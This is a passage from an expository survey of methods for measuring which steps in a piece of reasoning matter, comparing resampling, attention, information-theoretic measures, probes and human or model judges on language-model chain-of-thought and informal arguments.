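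In the recorded bit-count solution, the method links the plan to check "twenty bits" (sentence 12) to the discrepancy stated in sentence 43 and to the explanation of the leading zeros in sentence 66. It also links the decimal figure in sentence 32 to the later check of that figure. Sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance, is in none of the links that Bogdan and colleagues pick out. That makes sense if it mattered mainly because it started the calculation that followed.

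Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put all pairs of sentences in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But one would also expect a weak correlation if one of the methods worked badly. They acknowledge that blocking attention makes the model process information unlike any it normally receives.

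*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one model's solutions to AIME problems, the attention-blocking scores predicted the dependencies in the text better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to addition problems and found that the direct effects on the answer were concentrated near the end of the reasoning. But an early step with almost no direct effect can still determine the answer through the steps that follow.

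Bogdan and colleagues also measured attention without blocking it. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to earlier tokens. Some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences that many later sentences attend to. These sentences are mostly plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and seldom calculations. The researchers then disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when these were the heads that concentrated most, and to 37% when they were mostly random other heads in the same layers. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference. The experiment shows that receiver heads contribute to the model's performance, but it does not test whether the particular sentences they attend to matter.

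### Informal arguments and human reasoners

In the lookup task, changing a name determines what the new answer should be. Most informal arguments have no rule that determines exactly how the conclusion should change when a step changes. If the man in the swimming argument turns out to have dry hair, an observer should be less confident that he swam, but the argument doesn't determine how much less.

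Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks with a rule for deriving the final answer from intermediate ones. In one, a model answers several yes-or-no questions about a factual claim, and its answers determine the verdict. The researchers change some of the answers so that the verdict should flip. Averaged over twelve models, the verdict followed from the model's own answers 70% of the time, but it followed from the answers both before and after the edit only 46% of the time. Models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without the questions, so they had another way to reach a verdict. Somov and colleagues call such intermediate answers "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

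A model that ignores an edit may be reasoning well, since it can often detect that the edited answer is false. But the models in the study generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so good judgement can't fully explain why they ignored edits.

Another approach does not need a predicted answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used two versions of a prompt that posed a moral question, whether an author was in the wrong. It patched activations from the source version into the other and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved towards those of the source. Patching the closing question, or line breaks and punctuation, had 2.3 to 8.1 times as much effect as patching the same number of random tokens. A reason may therefore influence the output through activations at tokens that are not part of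 any step.

The indirect effect also depends on the choice of contrast. If someone had changed Warfield's count from 53 to 57, he would still have thought that 100 handouts were enough, so the indirect effect through the count would have been zero. Changing it to 130 would have reversed his conclusion.

Courts apply a version of the direct effect to human decisions. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An experimenter could study this by sending employers identical applications under different names, because the qualifications are on paper. An employer's private judgement that an applicant seems unreliable is also a step in the reasoning, but nobody can hold it fixed or copy it from another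 employer.

The closest substitute is to supply the judgement. Suppose an experimenter shows people a photograph of a man whose hair and clothes are either wet or dry, with a note saying either that his hair is wet or that it is dry. Each person judges whether he has been swimming. Four randomly chosen groups, one for each combination of photograph and note, would provide the four probabilities the analysis needs.

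The results would be hard to interpret. Readers may not adopt the note as their own judgement, especially when the photograph contradicts it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) stresses that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention in practice. The photograph may also prompt other thoughts, such as noticing a towel, that affect both the judgement about the hair and the verdict.

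Even without these problems, the experiment would give only averages across readers. If half the readers relied entirely on the note and half entirely on the photograph, the averages could look the same as if everyone gave some weight to both. The averages would therefore not settle the disputes about Warfield and about Lehrer's lawyer, which concern what one person's conclusion was based on.

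## Information gained at each step

A researcher who deletes, resamples or swaps a step learns how the reasoner responds to the change. Information gain measures something else: how much each step tells a reader about the answer. The gain from a step compares the probability that the reader gives to the answer before and after reading it:

gain = log₂ [ P(answer | earlier steps and this step) / P(answer | earlier steps) ].

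A step that doubles the probability gains 1 bit, and a step that halves it loses 1 bit.

In the swimming argument, the first sign raises the probability that the man has been swimming from 0.2 to 0.692, a gain of 1.79 bits. The second raises it to 0.953, a gain of 0.46 bits. The two signs are equally good evidence, so the wet suit contributes 1.79 bits if the observer notices it first and 0.46 bits if second. The total is 2.25 bits in either order. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would give each sign 1.13 bits.

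### Weight of evidence

The second sign adds less information because a probability cannot exceed 1. An observer who already gives the conclusion a probability of 0.692 can gain at most 0.53 bits, even from conclusive evidence such as a film of the man in the pool.

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, preferred a measure without this ceiling. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of evidence E for a hypothesis H as the logarithm of the factor by which E multiplies the odds of H:

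W = log [ odds of H after E / odds of H before E ] = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ].

Each sign in the swimming argument multiplies the odds by nine, so each has a weight of 3.17 bits whether it comes first or second. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits. Adding 3.17 bits twice gives 4.34 bits, or odds of 20.25 to 1.

Turing used these scores in 1941, with base-10 logarithms, and named the unit a "ban". According to Good, a tenth of a ban, or deciban, is about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. Each swimming sign is worth about 9.5 decibans.

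Good argued that the weight of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and not on the hypothesis's initial probability. The log ratio fails this requirement. It assigns 1 bit both to a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and to a rise from 0.5 to 1, although the first reflects weak evidence and the second reflects proof.

Weights of evidence can also depend on order. The total weight of two signs is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. This equals the sum of their separate weights when the signs are independent both among swimmers and among everyone else. If the signs always occur together, whichever is counted first has a weight of 3.17 bits and the other has none. Similarly, Good (2003) notes in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* that using the same piece of evidence a second time adds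 zero weight. So switching to odds removes the ceiling, but the credit a redundant step gets still depends on its position.

Many researchers use a third measure, the fall in entropy. It gives a surprising result here:

| Measure, in bits | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 1.79 | 0.46 |
| Weight of evidence | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Fall in entropy | −0.17 | 0.62 |

The first sign *raises* entropy because the observer was fairly sure that the man had not been swimming and is now less sure. The sign is still good evidence that he had been swimming, so a negative score on this measure doesn't mean that a step counts against the conclusion.

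### The scandal of deduction

All three measures have trouble with formal arguments. The answer to the bit-count problem follows from the question and the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner gives "nineteen" a probability of 1 before reading any of the steps. Every step therefore adds log₂(1/1) = 0 bits, and the dropped zero in step 3 gets the same score as the unnecessary remark that the number is even.

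D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the problem to the usual theory of semantic information, which holds that less probable statements contain more information. This theory has an odd consequence, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap accepted in 1953. A contradiction has a probability of zero, so it contains the most information. They wrote that such a sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true".

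A logical truth has a probability of 1 and contains no information. An argument is valid exactly when "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true" is a logical truth, so the conclusion of a valid argument adds no information to its premises. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", echoing C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka thought any clever first-year student could see that if deduction gives us no new information, logic and mathematics seem pointless.

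Carl Hempel argued that a theorem can be psychologically new to us but never objectively new. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought a suitable notation would let us see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Truth tables do this for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", by listing every combination of true and false. But each extra statement doubles the number of rows, so a table for thirty statements has more than a billion rows.

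Hintikka distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information cannot be computed in general, and deduction never increases it. Surface information is computable and grows when a deductive step brings new individuals into the argument. On this account, propositional deductions are uninformative because a mechanical procedure can check them all. D'Agostino and Floridi object that such a procedure is of little use if it takes too long to finish. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can settle every propositional problem in a feasible time.

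They propose that a deduction is informative if it needs "virtual information", which the premises do not contain but the reasoner must temporarily suppose. For example, the premises might say that today is either a Monday or a public holiday, and that the café closes on both. To conclude that the café is closed today, a reader supposes first that today is Monday and then that it is a holiday, although the premises establish neither. The depth of a deduction is the number of such suppositions the reasoner must nest inside one another, and deductions of depth zero are uninformative. A feasible algorithm exists for each fixed depth, and as the permitted depth grows, the system approaches full propositional logic. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends the hierarchy to degrees of belief, which approach ordinary probabilities in the same way.

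This explains why some deductions are hard, but it doesn't account for length. A chain of a thousand conditionals, each supplying the antecedent of the next, requires no suppositions and therefore has depth zero. The digit route of the bit-count argument uses arithmetic, which is outside this system, but it makes no suppositions either, so a measure of depth would not distinguish its steps from one another.

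### Information that a reader can use

Another response is to replace the ideal reasoner with a limited one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe a reader by a "predictive family" V, the set of prediction rules available to that reader. A rule f takes some input x and gives a probability to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any available rule can achieve:

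H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of −log₂ f\[x\](y).

The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which X lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information as Claude Shannon defined it. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can decrypt the message, so for that reader it is as informative as the original. For anyone else, it is almost useless until somebody decrypts it. Shannon's theory doesn't allow for this difference, because under its data processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about anything else.

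Usable information is an average over many cases, and it is never negative because Xu and colleagues require V to let the reader ignore the input. Two adaptations make it suitable for scoring steps. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which can be negative. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what an input adds to what the reader already has. Combining the two gives the log ratio again, but now a limited reader who has seen the question and the earlier steps assigns the probabilities.

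The steps of the bit-count argument can have different scores when the reader is limited. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a reader can't convert 66666 mentally and initially gives "nineteen" a probability of 0.3. Steps 1 and 2 count twenty bits, including leading zeros, which makes "twenty" look right and lowers the probability of "nineteen" to 0.1. Step 3 drops the zero and raises that probability to 0.95. Steps 1 and 2 together lose 1.58 bits, and step 3 gains 3.25.

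Yet step 3 depends on steps 1 and 2, because it subtracts from their count of twenty. A step can therefore be load-bearing and still have a negative gain. Order matters here too. If the same reader had already reached 0.95 by the size route, the whole digit route could add at most 0.07 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of what limited observers can learn from data, and likewise finds that the amount depends on the order of the data.

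The drawback of this repair is that a step no longer has one score, because the score depends on the reader. Someone who can convert hexadecimal numbers at a glance gains nothing from step 3, and neither does someone who has never heard of binary, at least until the text states the answer. Usable information addresses the question of confidence from the first section, but it doesn't show what the argument requires or how its author reached the conclusion.

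Experiments often use a language model as the reader. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to read other models' solutions to medical and mathematical problems. After each step, the researchers measured Qwen's perplexity on the correct answer and counted any fall as information gain. They note that a step can lower perplexity while relying on a false claim, so they checked the facts in the medical solutions separately.

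Their overall score for a solution is the average gain per step. When the falls are added, all the intermediate values cancel, so this average is the total fall divided by the number of steps. Splitting every step in two would therefore halve the score. The researchers found that training models on worked solutions lowered the score by 38.9% on average, and they attribute this to redundant steps. But the score would also drop if the trained models spread the same total gain over more steps.

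### Growing more certain and growing more correct

A researcher has to know the correct answer to calculate its log ratio. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, so a program can track it while the model is writing and stop the model once entropy levels off. However, the model may be growing more certain of a wrong answer.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*. A model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, then writes one of two possible steps with equal chance. One step raises the right answer's probability to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits, and the other lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. Both steps reduce entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, but the log probability of the right answer falls by 0.74 bits on average.

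The negative sign comes from the choice of measure, since the fall to 0.1 changes the log ratio more than the rise to 0.9 does. The average probability of the right answer stays at 0.5, and the average weight of evidence is exactly zero. The example still shows a model that always becomes more certain but on average makes no progress.

This does not conflict with the theorem, which Turing pointed out to Good in 1941, that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative and is zero only if the evidence is worthless. The theorem applies to evidence, which depends on the facts. A model's sentences are not observations of the answer, so no theorem guarantees that they lead towards it. If the two steps in the example were observations with the same effects on belief, the favourable one would turn up 90% of the time when the answer was right, and the average weight would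 be 2.54 bits. The model instead chooses between them as if by tossing a coin.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore assume the missing condition, which is that the average log gain for the right answer is positive among steps that lower entropy. Testing this directly would have taken too much computing, so they looked for a related pattern in sixteen models on four problem sets. At regular points in each solution, they sampled sixteen continuations, estimated the entropy of the answers and −log P(right answer), and calculated the correlation between the two. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become more certain as the right answer becomes more likely. The table shows some of the average correlations for GSM8K and for algebra problems from MATH.

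| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

On GSM8K, five of the seven base models, which have learned only to predict text, had correlations of about zero or below, while all nine models with further training had positive ones. The researchers also trained a small base model, Gemma 2 2B, on GSM8K's worked solutions, and its correlation rose from negative to positive during training. This is stronger evidence of training's effect than the comparison between finished models, which may differ in other ways. Shuffling the words of the reasoning brought the correlation close to zero or below in all four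 models tested, so the length of the text alone can't explain the pattern.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the poor results on MATH to problems that were too hard for the models. This is doubtful for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had the worst result. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the same model solved 88% of MATH-500 problems and wrote about 3,700 tokens of reasoning per problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped each continuation at 600 tokens and put any without a readable answer into a single "null" category. If nearly every continuation falls into that category, the model looks very certain and the right answer looks very improbable, which would produce a negative correlation regardless of the model's ability.

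Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, reports a similar association on MATH with a separate model, Qwen3-8B, as the reader. The reader's entropy over the answer fell steadily as it read correct solutions, and in the harder subjects it stayed level or rose as it read wrong ones. Part of this contrast may reflect problem difficulty, because the correct and wrong solutions mostly came from different problems. The probability that the reader gave to the right answer did not consistently separate correct solutions from wrong ones, so the falling entropy seems to have tracked something other than growing confidence in the right answer.

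### Predictable steps

The entropy in these studies measures uncertainty about the answer, while Li and colleagues measure uncertainty about the step. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of a step is the sum of the entropies of these probabilities at each token in the step. It is zero if the model gave every token in the step a probability of 1.

They prove that this number limits how much a step can reveal about the answer A:

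I(step; A | all other steps) ≤ H(step | earlier steps).

The left side is the average information the step adds about the answer for someone who already has the rest of the solution. The bound holds because a step can't provide more information about the answer than there is uncertainty about the step itself, and knowing the later steps can't increase that uncertainty on average. *Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) uses the same bound with only the earlier steps given, as part of a method for rewarding useful steps during training.

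Li and colleagues infer that low-entropy steps are probably redundant. To test this, they had a model write a full solution, replaced some of its steps with a placeholder, and asked for the answer. On fifty problems, accuracy held steady until they had replaced 80% of the steps, starting with the lowest entropy. With randomly chosen steps it began to fall at 40%. When they started with the highest-entropy steps it fell at once, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no reasoning at all. They then replaced the lowest-entropy 80% on several standard tests:

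| Model and test | Accuracy, full solution | Accuracy, shortened | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 56.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, AIME 2024 | 65.5% | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, AIME 2025 | 58.6% | 51.7% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 81.5% | 44.9% |

Each drop in AIME score is only about two problems, too few to tell whether the method reduces accuracy. The savings are well below 80% because the steps the method removed were shorter than average.

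The experiment shows that the model doesn't need most of the predictable steps to read the answer off a finished solution. It doesn't show that the model could have written the solution without them, because Li and colleagues kept every high-entropy step, including those the model had derived from the steps they removed.

The bound does not show that a step is redundant either. Like advantage, it reflects what an observer who knows the model well would learn from the step. The model may still depend on the text of a step that such an observer could predict, as in the logical expression that Du and colleagues discuss.

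The bound is also weaker in practice. The limit for several steps together is the sum of their entropies, and the sum over 80% of a long solution may be large enough to allow any effect on the answer. Li and colleagues also recommend dividing a step's entropy by its length, since long steps otherwise score higher, but the bound does not apply to that average. For example, a step of a hundred tokens that averages 0.1 bits per token has a total entropy of 10 bits, which is enough to pick one answer out of a thousand.

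Their comparison with single tokens shows that predictable text can still be necessary. When they removed the most predictable tokens from anywhere in the reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply after the first 20%. Removing whole steps did not reduce accuracy until about 40% of the tokens were gone. They explain that a common word or an operator may be easy to predict but still essential to the sentence.

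### The commitment boundary

Researchers can also look for the point in a solution where the gains stop. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut solutions off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its preferred answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". They studied three models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only solutions in which the reasoning clearly affected the answer.

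The rise was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in a solution was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The rise also tended to come early. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning, although the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work.

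In many solutions, the model strongly favored a different answer for a while before the boundary, then dropped it. These solutions were about twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To check this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of trials if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. When they altered half, the figures were 27% and 72%.

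This comparison exaggerates the difference. The model could still read the correct earlier part when the later part was altered, but altering the earlier part also meant removing everything after it, including any check that might have corrected the error. And if altering half the numbers in the later part changes the answer in 28% of trials, the model still uses that part to some extent.

The boundary may also come after the step that decided the answer, because stating a plan has little effect on forced answers. In the recorded bit-count solution, sentence 13 proposed the decimal calculation, but the boundary would fall somewhere after the model had worked out a decimal value.

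To save computing, Scalena and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise from a model's activations when its answer had settled, and stopped the reasoning there. The largest median saving was 55% of tokens, for Gemma on MATH-500. There, the detector fired too early in 16% of solutions and entirely missed the point where the answer settled in 25%. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, the setting that stopped the reasoning most readily saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while a stricter setting saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

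They caution that the later reasoning may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence. It may also contain a second route to the answer. If a model works through steps 1 to 3 of the bit-count argument and then steps 4 and 5, its answer settles at step 3, and the size route looks as unnecessary as the remark that the number is even. But in the recorded solution, the model first arrived at twenty, and the size route corrected it. A detector that treated the model's confidence in twenty as a settled answer would have stopped it before the correction.

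## Whether a step that looks essential is essential

Causal tests of a step require rollouts, edits or access to a model's probabilities. Most people who read a piece of reasoning have none of these, so they judge which steps matter from the text alone. Researchers have compared such judgements, made by both people and language models, with the results of causal tests.

### What human readers pick

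Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates 50 multiple-choice questions about language models' solutions to grade-school word problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Deleting one of the four, but not any of the others, made the model write something different in place of the target. The graduates had to pick that sentence, and they could see how the model's new sentence began.

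Readers were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question or having a scientific or technical education didn't improve their accuracy. At least half the readers agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but the most popular answer was right on only ten of those.

One question suggests why. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without the restatement, the model can still get the figure from the problem, whereas without the "Hmm" sentence it starts planning what to find first. A reader who picked the restatement would have correctly identified the sentence that contains the target's information, but the correct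 answer is the sentence that led the model to state that information at that point.

The test also deletes one sentence at a time, so it gives no weight to a statement that the text makes twice. The model always took its most probable next word, so when two continuations were nearly tied, a slight change could make it write a different sentence. Readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but only 20.9%, which is below chance, on those by a Qwen model. They may have consistently preferred a kind of sentence that the test doesn't count, but with only about 25 questions per model, a few odd ones could also explain the below-chance score.

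### Language models as judges and critics

Du and colleagues gave a similar task to four Qwen language models. Each model acted as a judge. It received a question, a complete solution and one step from that solution, and estimated the step's advantage, which is the change the step made to the probability of the solution's final answer. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four, generated the solutions.

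Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step inconsequential would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore scored each judge's ranking of the steps by the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

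Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. Using half of the rollouts to predict labels derived from the other half gave a score of about 0.6, an estimate of the best achievable score, or noise ceiling. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about three times chance but roughly a ninth of the ceiling. Asking judges for the probability of the answer before and after a step and taking the difference gave scores close to chance at every model size.

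To estimate how much a step raised the chance of an answer, a judge has to understand the argument and also know how likely the model was to reach that answer without the step. A large model acting as judge may rate a step as unremarkable even though a much smaller model usually gets it wrong.

Critics can learn some of this from examples. Du and colleagues trained the same four models on rollout results from five mathematics datasets and tested them on held-out solutions.

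| Area under the precision-recall curve | Solutions with wrong answers | Solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, about the highest rate possible given the noise. In right solutions, only 8% to 16% were.

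Du and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that wrong solutions often have a consequential step in which the model just gives its final answer, and such steps are easy to spot. The other is that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a right answer.

Another of their results supports the first explanation. When they labelled steps by their effect on the probability of the *correct* answer, the critics did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones, relative to chance. A step that announces a wrong answer can greatly raise the probability of that answer while hardly changing that of the correct one, which may already be near zero, so the new labels remove many of the easy cases. They still count a mistake that ruins a promising solution, so critics that were good at recognising mistakes should still have done somewhat better on wrong solutions.

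The largest critic did little better than the smallest on the original task, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little usable information about importance. But all the critics learned from solutions to at most 150 problems, so more training data might have helped.

### Reading importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues compared a reader of the text with probes, small classifiers that they trained on a model's activations. Each probe received the activations for one step, averaged over its tokens, and classified the step as important or removable. The labels came from a search for a short core of each solution. Important steps remained at the end of the search, and removable steps were cut in its first stage. They left out steps that were cut later, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

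The test sets contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. For all five models, the probes were right at least 80% of the time on both mathematics collections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text and had no training on the task, was right at most 60% of the time, even when given the whole solution. When the probes received activations for a step without the problem and the earlier steps, their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

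A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so a probe that reads them can predict the step's importance before the model writes anything that uses the step. Scalena and colleagues found something similar with their detector for settled answers, which also worked on kinds of task not in its training data.

Nikankin and colleagues used the model's gradients, an internal signal, to decide which steps to try deleting first, so a probe that uses the same model's internals might be predicting the gradient ranking rather than the effect of deletion. As a control, they made new labels by deleting steps in random order and trained new probes on them. These probes were right 75% to 83% of the time, while probes trained on labels assigned at random scored 50%. That is good evidence that the probes detect removability itself. The comparison with Gemini is still unfair, because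 the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples and Gemini had none.

The results also don't show that the text lacks the information. A model computes its activations from the text, so a reader who could do the same computation would have everything the probe has. Nikankin and colleagues also ran one model's solutions through a different model and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted importance for the first model about as well as probes on its own activations did. The information was therefore available in another model that had only the solution as input, although prompting Gemini did not elicit it. In the terms of the previous section, the activations make the information usable for a simple classifier.

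The probes' 80% looks more impressive than the critics' scores partly because the probes were tested on balanced sets. If only 1.8% of steps are important, as in Du and colleagues' data, a probe that is right about 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones would correctly flag about 14 of every 1,000 steps and wrongly flag about 196. Only about 7% of its flags would be right.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained probes to predict resampling-based importance scores. It reports that the probes identify important sentences reliably and with a tiny fraction of the compute that rollouts need. It argues that this suggests the scores reflect the model's own computation rather than the way researchers measure them. That seems too strong, because a probe can also learn to predict a consistent measurement error. If resampling tended to overrate plans,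 for instance, a probe that detected plans would reproduce the error.

### What the argument needs and what moved the reasoner

Another possible explanation for Gemini's low score is that its instructions and the labels used different definitions of a removable sentence. The instructions called a sentence removable if, without it, every later sentence kept its logical support and the answer could still be derived. The labels recorded whether the model still got the answer right. For example, when the digit-counting route of the bit-count argument has no backup, the count of twenty bits depends on the number of digits in step 1, so Gemini could reasonably call that step essential. But a model can probably do without the step, as noted earlier, in which case the label would be "removable" and Gemini's sound judgement about the argument would be marked wrong.

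The same mismatch may help explain why, in the deletion experiments, pruning by Gemini's ranking left more text than pruning at random. Gemini had to rank steps by their contribution to the answer, so it probably put remarks and restatements, which are often the most predictable sentences, first in the deletion order. Deleting them early could make the remaining text look unnatural to the model, and the search would then reject further deletions because they fail its naturalness test. If this conjecture is right, a sensible ranking of the argument's steps can be a poor order for deleting them.

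The defence works less well for the other two studies. Levy and colleagues told readers to choose the sentence whose absence would change what the model wrote, and Du and colleagues asked judges to estimate a change in the model's behaviour. Low scores in these studies show that readers were bad at predicting the model, but not that they misunderstood the argument. To find out whether they did, researchers could ask readers two questions about each step, whether the conclusion needs it and what the model would do without it. They could then mark the first answer against a dependency graph and the second against rollouts.

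In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University directly tested whether steps that look critical for justifying an answer also help cause it. As with Nadia's message, a step can do one without the other. For example, a person may remember what 4 + 7 is and write out the working only because someone asked for it.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers, which the model may be able to do without written steps. For example, the standard solution for 111 + 435 is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They prepared 256 solutions in this format, changed a number in one step, and checked whether the next result changed to match. If 511 + 30 is changed to 611 + 30, a model that uses the written number should write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the change 39% of the time. Even when it only had to copy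 the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

When the model could continue freely after an error, it pointed the error out and corrected it in 73% of the 60 continuations that the researchers classified by hand. In another 13%, it carried the error through its working but still gave the correct sum, which must have come from somewhere other than the working. For example, one solution for 148 + 753 reached 601 and then gave the sum as 901.

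Another 10% added a step that cancelled the error. One rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues count this as justifying an answer the model had already computed. But 500 − 325 is 175, so writing this step required only the second number in the question, not the sum.

Their other experiments suggest that changing a step can stop the model from using it. The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered sums and imposed them on altered ones. The model then followed the altered number 73% of the time, up from 21% without this intervention. Imposing patterns recorded from other altered sums gave only 15%, so fixing the attention did not by itself produce the rise. The model may therefore use the step much more when it is unaltered than the first experiment implied.

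A supplementary test supports this. The figure 511 appears twice, once as a result and once as the start of the next addition. Changing only the first copy altered the next result 9% of the time, and changing only the second did so 21% of the time. Changing both altered it every time. Most of the next result's apparent independence from this step therefore arose because the edit changed one copy but not the other, which made the text contradict itself. A reader who thought that 541 depended on 511 would have been right about both the argument and the model, but the simplest causal test would usually have found no dependence.

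### Testing the measures

Low agreement with a causal test may come from errors in the test. Researchers can check a test by applying it to cases where they already know the answer. Du and colleagues generated artificial series of rollout results, each with a jump at a known step, and looked for the jumps with their changepoint method and with a separate significance test at each step.

| | Changepoint method | Separate tests |
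|---|---|---|
| Finds a jump of 0.2 | 73–77% | 38–42% |
| Finds a jump of 0.3 | 96% | 81–82% |
| Reports a jump in a flat series | under 0.04% | 14–25% |

This shows that the changepoint method is good at locating sudden changes in probability, but it can't show that such changes are the right thing to look for.

To test a measure of what caused an answer, researchers need cases where they know the cause. They could create some by editing a fact that a model has stored, a technique that *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) draws on. Suppose they edit a model to treat Lyon as the capital of France, and its answer to "Is the French capital on the Rhône?" changes from "no" to "yes". The edit must have caused the change, so a good measure should rate an explanation that mentions Lyon as more faithful than one that mentions Paris. An edit can also disturb related facts, so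 researchers would have to check that it worked as intended.

Informal reasoning seldom has such a clear answer key. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day student project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had models decide 92 invented criminal cases. Resampling mostly picked out sentences that recalled facts, rather than the plans and doubts that stand out in mathematics. The top-scoring sentences overlapped little between measures, but the students compared them by eye and used different models for different measures.

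They also interrupted one model after each sentence and recorded which way it leaned. In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat, and he denied intending to sell it. The model leaned sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It moved back towards neutral after the next sentence, which gave his innocent explanation for the scale and bags. A reader could have predicted both shifts from those two sentences.
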